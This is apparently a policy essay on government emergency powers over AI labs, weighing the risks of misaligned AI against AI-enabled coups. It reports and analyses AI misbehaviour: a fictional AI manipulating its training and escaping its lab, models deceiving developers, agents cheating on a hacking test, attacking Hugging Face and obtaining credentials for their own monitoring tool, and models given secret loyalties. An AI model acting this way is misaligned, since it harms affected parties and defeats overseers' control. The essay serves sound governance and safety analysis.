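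| Measure | First ruling against it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Day 22 | Day 55 |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | Day 113 | After the Supreme Court's ruling on day 381 |
| Government-wide ban on Claude, 2026 | Day 27 | By day 40 |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law | None | Still in force in early December |

The tariff case was about the limits of a statute, so the justices did not need to decide whether the emergencies were genuine. The importers who won had already spent a year paying an illegal tax. The government can at least refund a tax, but it cannot give a lab back the customers it lost.

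In three of the four cases, a measure stayed in force beyond the first month because judges were reluctant to interfere before the final ruling. This caution makes sense if the danger may be real, and any government that halts a model will ask judges for the same caution. If halts expired automatically, an unsure judge would not have to choose between lifting a halt and letting it continue indefinitely.

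### The export-control directive of June

On 12 June, nine days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive against two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but did not publish the directive's legal basis. Access returned in stages by 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

The danger may well have been real. Anthropic had introduced an earlier Mythos model in April through a programme for defensive cybersecurity work, and had briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use it. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software can also help attackers, so its safety depends heavily on safeguards that block harmful requests. If officials had learned of a reliable way past those safeguards, a quick restriction was reasonable. The return of access within three weeks also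 fits this reading, since an administration seeking revenge would have had little reason to relent so soon.

But the same administration had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in February and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences. It was also fighting Anthropic in two courts when it issued the directive. Officials with that history deserve less benefit of the doubt. A short restriction can also be a convenient punishment because it ends before a judge can rule on it.

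The most useful missing evidence is how the government treated other companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. If the method used on Fable 5 was unusually easy or exposed unusually dangerous abilities, the government had a reason to single out Anthropic. But if it worked equally well on a rival's comparable model and officials left that model alone, the safety concern looks much more like a pretext. Officials have published too little for outsiders to tell which is true.

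Secrecy weakened review more in June than it had in March. The government filed its whole record on the supply-chain designation on the court's public docket, so Lin could compare the dates of Michael's memo and Hegseth's post. Outsiders had no such record to check after the June directive, which was the basis of Londoño's complaint.

The law may also have made a challenge harder. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for restricting commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute the Supreme Court applied in the census case. If the directive rested on the 2018 act, Anthropic could still have argued that the government was punishing its speech, but it could not have brought an ordinary claim that the stated reason was contrived.

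A lawsuit would also have been too slow to shorten the restriction by much. In March, Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after suing. If it had sued on 12 June and a judge had moved equally fast, the ruling would have come on 29 June, two days before access was fully restored. When a restriction is that short, a court can do little more than rule afterwards on whether it was legal. Such a ruling would still help deter the next restriction, but only if officials have to record their reasons.

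### What a purpose-built statute would have changed

The narrower supply-chain law already had safeguards against abuse. Before making a designation, the Secretary has to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

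The required steps did not prevent the designation. Hegseth signed the finding without any supporting analysis. His letters to the committees discussed no alternatives, and Congress did not ask for more. The risk assessment came from Michael, whose contract talks had caused the quarrel. The steps were useful later, because Lin could cite specific duties that officials had skipped and did not have to rest her ruling on motive alone. Procedural rules like these do more to help judges recognise a pretext than to deter officials from using one.

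An AI emergency law would probably not have affected the Pentagon's action. Hegseth's stated concern was the reliability of a military supplier, not a catastrophe, so even the FRONTIER Act's rule against using other laws for catastrophic risk would not have stopped him. A government buys and regulates so much that an official blocked under one statute can often use another. For example, on the day the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, the president announced new ones under a different trade law.

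The June directive is closer to what the bills cover. A new statute would have improved its fairness more than its speed, since the government was able to act without one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the government to tell the company in writing how to get the restriction lifted and to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, neither of which it had to do in June. But that text would not have given Anthropic a quicker hearing. If the company had asked for one on 13 June, the Secretary could have waited until 13 July to decide, twelve days after access actually returned, and no court could have heard an ordinary challenge in the meantime.

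Speed would matter more in the Friday case, where a model in internal use has left its permitted environment. Export controls deal with sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals, so they might not let officials stop the lab's American employees from running the model. Without a clear statute, lawyers could lose hours that night looking for one they could use.

### How far two cases can go

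Both actions came from one administration against one company, so they are weak evidence of how often governments misuse such powers. They are also cases that became public. The Pentagon told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, but there is no way to know how many had doubts and kept quiet. If a company gives in to a threat, there is usually no order for a court to review.

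The evidence of motive was also unusually strong. Officials insulted the company in public, ordered the conclusion before the analysis, and sent a friendly email to the supposed saboteur. Lin's ruling shows that a court can catch a pretext when officials are this careless. If they had asked for the memo first and posted nothing, Lin would have had much less evidence of motive. Even with this evidence, another court found that speech had not been the cause.

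The two cases also don't show how much harm review can do when the danger is real. Lin found no sign after five months that her injunction had harmed national security, but she had blocked a ban on buying a product that the Pentagon had used for two years. A judge who lets an escaping model run again takes a much larger risk. The June directive might have been a better test if officials had published their evidence about the bypass, because outside experts could then have judged whether 19 days of restriction prevented anything.

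## Whether misalignment or concentrated power is the larger danger

People who agree about how fast courts work and how often they catch a pretext can still want opposite laws, because they fear different things. Some think the worst danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody intended and escapes human control. Others think it is concentrated power, in which a small group uses AI to gain power that the rest of society can no longer check. In the Friday case, the first group worries about what the model might do before Monday, while the second worries about what the president might do with a critic's company.

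In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats misalignment and concentrated power as analogous dangers, and many technical defences work against both. For example, a method that stops one AI system from secretly giving another a harmful instruction should also help stop a person from doing so. Emergency powers are different, because a law that makes it easier for a government to stop a rogue AI also makes it easier to stop a product made by one of its critics.

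### The case for putting misalignment first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the starkest case for fearing misalignment in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI system on huge amounts of data and reward it for good results rather than writing its aims by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from the finished model what aims it has. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at everything that matters) would almost certainly have aims that differ from ours. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to switch the system off. They conclude that such a system would kill everyone in pursuit of its aims, even if it didn't hate people.

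The book illustrates this with a fictional AI called Sable. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, summarises the story. Sable manipulates its own training to reinforce its aims and copies itself out of the lab. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to the physical world. It eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

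Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They think an American superintelligence would be about as bad as a Chinese one, because both would probably be misaligned and neither government would control the result. The same reasoning applies to a president who seizes a lab to rule through its models. The president would need an AI that obeys, and Barnett and Scher think learning to make one could take decades.

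Someone who accepts all this will see wrongful use of emergency powers as a serious but lesser evil. People can rebuild a ruined company, and even a dictatorship leaves survivors who might one day overthrow it. Still, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher ask how to protect the machinery for a worldwide halt from illegitimate power grabs, and they refer readers to research on AI-enabled coups. They also ask how to balance false alarms against missed emergencies, and leave the question open.

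The July 2026 essay disputes how likely a Sable is and describes another story, *AI 2027*, as much more realistic. In that story, each generation of AI systems helps to build the next, until one deceives its developers and makes its successor even more misaligned. The essay does not rule this out but argues that it has become less likely and that there would be warning signs. Its main evidence is how current models fail. A model asked to do a task may cheat or break an obvious rule to finish it, but it generally does not pretend to do the task while secretly working towards something unrelated. The essay calls this pattern "bounded misalignment".

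As long as misalignment stays bounded, developers can use one model to monitor another, because two models with different instructions share no secret aim to collude on. The monitor can also be a strong model, rather than a weaker one they trust more. Good monitoring would give officials earlier warning, and so more time to involve a judge.

The essay appeared on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack fits the description fairly well, since the agents were trying to score well on a hacking test, but it also shows how much harm bounded misalignment can do. The agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, which should reduce confidence that monitors will give warning in time.

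MIRI's supporters could also reply that the failures of today's models are weak evidence about a system that can hide its aims. The essay concedes that tests for such scheming will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. The possibility of hidden aims is a good reason for caution in general, but it gives an official little help in judging a particular model, because it applies equally to every model that behaves well.

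### The case that a few people could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators need help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and workers have to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the leader falls. Advanced AI could do their jobs, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this might let a small group seize power:

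- Leaders could openly have military and government AI systems trained to obey one person instead of the law.
- Insiders at a lab could give a model a secret loyalty to themselves, and have it pass that loyalty on to each model it helps to build, until armies and ministries depend on such models.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and hack into opponents' computers.

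Even without AI, a coup can take very few people. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A small force can succeed if it keeps everyone else from coordinating against it. But mature democracies have almost never had coups, so the argument depends on AI removing whatever has protected them.

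Heads of state matter most for the design of emergency powers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a leader who has the government's AI systems trained to be loyal to the leader personally and later cancels an election. The systems would break the law for the leader, and many of the officials who might have refused would already have lost their jobs to automation. A control order would bring a president closer to this by providing access, on the first day, to some of the best models and to the staff and computers needed to train loyal ones.

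Fear of concentrated power is not always a reason to keep the state weak, because the danger can also come from an AI lab. If a chief executive planted a secret loyalty in a model bound for the army, that would be an emergency, and a halt order might be the only quick way to stop it. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

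A government takeover of the industry also would not necessarily leave the state in charge. Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario in which the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Within a few years those advisers draft most of the proposals and assess the options, and they quietly favour the company. The company's executives end up controlling the government.

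Hadshar also expects power to concentrate without any coup. If AI companies came to pay most of a government's taxes, politicians would have less reason to care about voters. Biased AI advisers could keep people from noticing. A judge reviewing a halt order could do little about either problem, so only part of the danger from concentrated power bears on how to check emergency powers.

Those who rank concentrated power close to extinction as a danger do so largely because it might be permanent. Dictators die, but AI systems could go on enforcing their wishes indefinitely. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed human workers, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Davidson has even argued in a separate essay that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

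The people making this case acknowledge its weak points. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, similar to what has happened before. In her profile, she grants that capable AI may become widely distributed and that people who hold power today will fight to keep it. 80,000 Hours still ranks a takeover by AI itself as the most pressing problem. Davidson and Hadshar both work at the research organisation Forethought, so the interview, the profile and the coup report are not independent evidence. Nor are the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and MIRI's governance papers independent of each other.

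Which danger is larger depends largely on whether AI that reliably obeys its owners comes before AI that nobody can control. MIRI's argument that a dictator could not command a superintelligence is strong if a dictator needs one. But a government could use much less capable systems to watch everyone, censor everything and run a loyal drone force. If those systems arrive several years before superintelligence, the danger from concentrated power would come first.

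### What forecasters have estimated

Published estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled coup are scarce. Davidson discussed the risk in July 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution carried the same interview in August as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), which puts the likelihood at 10% over the next 30 years.

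There are many more estimates for misalignment, and they vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that misaligned AI destroys humanity's future at about 10% over the next century. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely humans were to lose control of AI with results as bad as extinction. The median answer was 10%, with no time limit. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that humanity would go extinct if anyone built superintelligence with present methods, but their claim leaves open whether anyone will.

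Spread evenly over time, Davidson's figure comes to about 0.35% a year and Ord's to about 0.1%. On those numbers, coups are the larger danger if a coup would do more than about 30% as much harm as the catastrophe Ord has in mind. With the 0.38% figure, coups are the larger danger even if a coup would do only 1.4% as much harm as extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone within 30 years would consider misalignment the larger danger even if a coup were just as bad as extinction.

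None of this settles much, because the forecasters answered different questions and had no record of similar events to learn from. Davidson's estimate also covers coups by executives and generals, which a judge checking the president's orders would not prevent. The July 2026 essay gives no percentages. Its guess is that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures rather than either danger alone.

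### Turning beliefs into a rule

The inequality for acting first or checking first dealt with a single decision about one model. Legislators have to choose a rule for many years of decisions, most of them about models that do not exist yet. For them, a prior check is worth having if

*a* × *r* × *A* > *g* × *h* × *M*,

where

- *a* is the number of pretextual attempts a year,
- *r* is the share of them that the check stops,
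- *A* is the harm done by one successful attempt,
- *g* is the number of real emergencies a year,
- *h* is the chance that the delay turns an emergency into a catastrophe,
- *M* is the harm done by that catastrophe.

The left side is the harm from abuse that the check prevents each year, and the right side is the harm its delay causes. Suppose a government attempts a pretext once in 20 years (*a* = 0.05) and faces a real emergency once in 50 (*g* = 0.02). Suppose also that a successful pretext does 100 units of harm and a catastrophe does 1,000. These numbers and the values of *r* and *h* below are invented.

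| Rule | *r* | *h* | Harm prevented | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior check, when delay is fairly safe | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Prior check, when delay is more dangerous | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Provisional order with review soon after | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The prior check is worth having only if the chance that the delay will be disastrous is below 12.5%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 10% from 20%, so two reasonable people could look at the same evidence about the speed of AI emergencies and disagree about whether to require the check.

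The provisional order does better than either version of the prior check. It stops slightly less abuse but causes almost no delay, so it comes out 1.8 units ahead, compared with 0.5 for the prior check in its better case. It would beat the prior check's better case even if later review stopped only 15% of pretexts.

Even 15% is not guaranteed. Lifting a wrongful halt after five weeks does not undo the harm of those weeks, so *r* has to measure how much harm review prevents, not how often the government eventually loses. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an official could let a pretextual order lapse before any court could hear an ordinary challenge, so *r* for that kind of abuse might be close to zero.

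The inequality also shows how two people who agree about courts could favor different laws because they fear different things. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times worse than in the table (*M* = 10,000) would reject the prior check, because it would add 20 units of harm and prevent only 2.5. They would find even the provisional order's safeguards barely worthwhile. If *A* is ten times larger instead, the prior check prevents 25 units of harm and adds 2, so it would be worthwhile even with a much longer delay.

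### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation stops working once human extinction is included. If *M* is a million, the provisional order's small delay causes 200 units of harm a year and its safeguards prevent 2. By that logic, an official should not even stop to write down a reason for acting. One reply is that few emergencies would kill everyone. If one in a thousand would, and the rest did little harm, *M* would average about 1,000 again. Another is that a permanent dictatorship would also affect every later generation, so *A* should grow too. If *A* grows in proportion to *M*, the comparison is as close as before. But this second reply works only for actions that could plausibly lead to a permanent dictatorship, such as taking over a leading lab, and switching off one chatbot for three weeks is almost certainly not one of them.

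Officials also respond to the checks they face. If a president who expects a judge to look at the evidence tries to use the power on a pretext three times a century instead of five, the prior check prevents 3.5 units of harm a year and is worth having while *h* is below 17.5%. A later check may deter less, because officials can choose a punishment that ends before the review begins. The June restriction on Anthropic, whatever its motive, lasted only 19 days.

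Judges catch honest mistakes as well as pretexts. If officials raise a false alarm every five years, each one does 5 units of harm, and a judge stops 30% of them, the prior check prevents another 0.3 units of harm a year. But a judge may also refuse a sound request. A 5% chance of that in a real emergency adds 1 unit of harm a year, assuming each refusal ends in catastrophe. With both effects included and *h* at 10%, the prior check prevents 2.8 units of harm and causes 3.0, so it is no longer worth having.

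The inequality assumes that the government should have the power at all. With the table's numbers, a provisional order still leaves 3 units of abuse a year, because later review misses 60% of the pretexts. Real emergencies would do 20 units of harm a year if none were stopped. The power therefore has to avert catastrophe in at least 15% of real emergencies to outweigh the abuse. A halt order would miss even this modest target if companies usually noticed their escaped models as late as OpenAI did.

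None of the quantities will stay constant, either. According to the July essay, misalignment changes continuously as AI systems help to build their successors, and it will either grow or shrink because staying level would take an odd coincidence. If misalignment grows, *g* and *h* will rise together. Courts could also fall behind. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that today's checks and balances "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds", and may not work against a leader with a vast AI workforce. The essay also notes that courts and legislatures have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive has.

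As a remedy, it suggests giving AI to the overseers too. Officials could let an AI monitor read secret files that they would never show an outside expert, because they can erase its memory afterwards. Nor can anyone hide a fact from the monitor by handing over a huge number of documents. For a judge with one weekend to read a lab's logs, such a tool could both raise *r* and lower *h*. Someone other than the lab or the president would need to supply it, since a biased tool would mislead the judge more efficiently than a biased official would.

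### How each danger can feed the other

The inequality treats abuse and catastrophe as separate events, but a wrongful takeover could make a real emergency more likely. Many of the researchers who understand a lab's models might leave rather than work for the government. Officials who seized the lab to use its models would have a reason to cut short any tests that delayed them. The harm of the catastrophe they risked would then belong on the left side, as part of *A*.

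Coups and misalignment are also linked, because people who seize power through AI have to trust it with almost everything. They cannot have many humans monitor it, since most humans would oppose what they are doing. These conditions are close to ideal for a misaligned system. Other countries would also keep racing to develop AI. A human takeover would therefore probably not rule out an AI takeover. Suppose it did, by ending the race between companies, and was a tenth as bad. Then anyone who thinks an AI takeover is more than 10% likely would have to welcome the human one, which is a disturbing conclusion.

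80,000 Hours points out that leaders who suspect their AI is misaligned may hesitate to use it for a power grab, in case it turns on them. It also thinks audits of what models have learned would help against both misalignment and power grabs, since an auditor looking for a model's hidden aims might find aims that a person put there.

A badly designed halt could both concentrate power and make the AI race less safe, even if officials impose it as an honest response to a real attack. In the July essay's scenario, a terrorist group uses AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and bars all new models from general release. The labs and the security agencies keep using theirs. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, China begins its own secret project, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

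### Quick halts and slow takeovers

People who fear misalignment and people who fear concentrated power can still agree on much of what to do in the first few weeks of an emergency. A quick halt order gives the first group most of what it needs, because it stops the model from running while investigators look for copies. It should worry the second group relatively little, because nobody, including the president, can use a model that is switched off. A halt can also stop a chief executive from using a model that is secretly loyal to them.

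That agreement depends on whom the order covers. An order that cuts off the public but lets the Pentagon keep using the model gives officials exclusive access to it, which is one of the three routes to a coup. An order against one lab can give the same advantage to a rival lab friendly with officials, if the rival's model is just as dangerous and stays on. People who fear concentrated power should therefore insist that a halt apply to the government's own use of the model, with a narrow exception for investigators, and to every model with the same fault. People who fear misalignment have no reason to object, since a dangerous model is still dangerous when the military uses it.

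Control orders are harder to justify. A fast takeover of a lab is close to what people who fear concentrated power are trying to prevent. Review would also catch less abuse, because officials would control the evidence. Suppose review stops only 10% of takeovers attempted on a pretext, and each one that succeeds does 2,000 units of harm. Abuse then does 90 units of harm a year. If taking over the lab would avert catastrophe in an extra 5% of emergencies compared with a halt alone, and a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, the gain is 1 unit.

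For someone who sets *M* at a million, however, the gain is 1,000 units, and the takeover looks well worth the abuse. People who put misalignment first therefore cannot justify opposing control orders by the risk of dictatorship alone. They must also believe that a state-run lab would be no safer than a private one. Barnett and Scher do. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a coordinated international halt but high under a US government project to build advanced AI, the same rating they give to private companies racing with little regulation. If they are right, the extra 5% is really zero or less, so the takeover brings no gain even when *M* is a million.

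Critics of a government AI project could be wrong. They acknowledge that it could impose safeguards centrally and would make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous models. 80,000 Hours adds that a developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety. These are serious arguments for public control of AI development, and they might persuade someone that the state should eventually take over the labs. But the state would need months to recruit staff, secure buildings and decide what the project was for. A legislature could debate the takeover in that time, while a halt order kept any dangerous model switched off.

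The two groups also disagree about long halts. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide moratorium that could last decades, under a treaty with the same rules for every country, and they think this carries less risk of authoritarian rule than any other way of imposing one. The July essay proposes narrow restrictions tied to specific, measurable risks. It treats a verified pause as an option worth researching, but warns that very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power, and that a pause might protect today's leading labs from new competitors.
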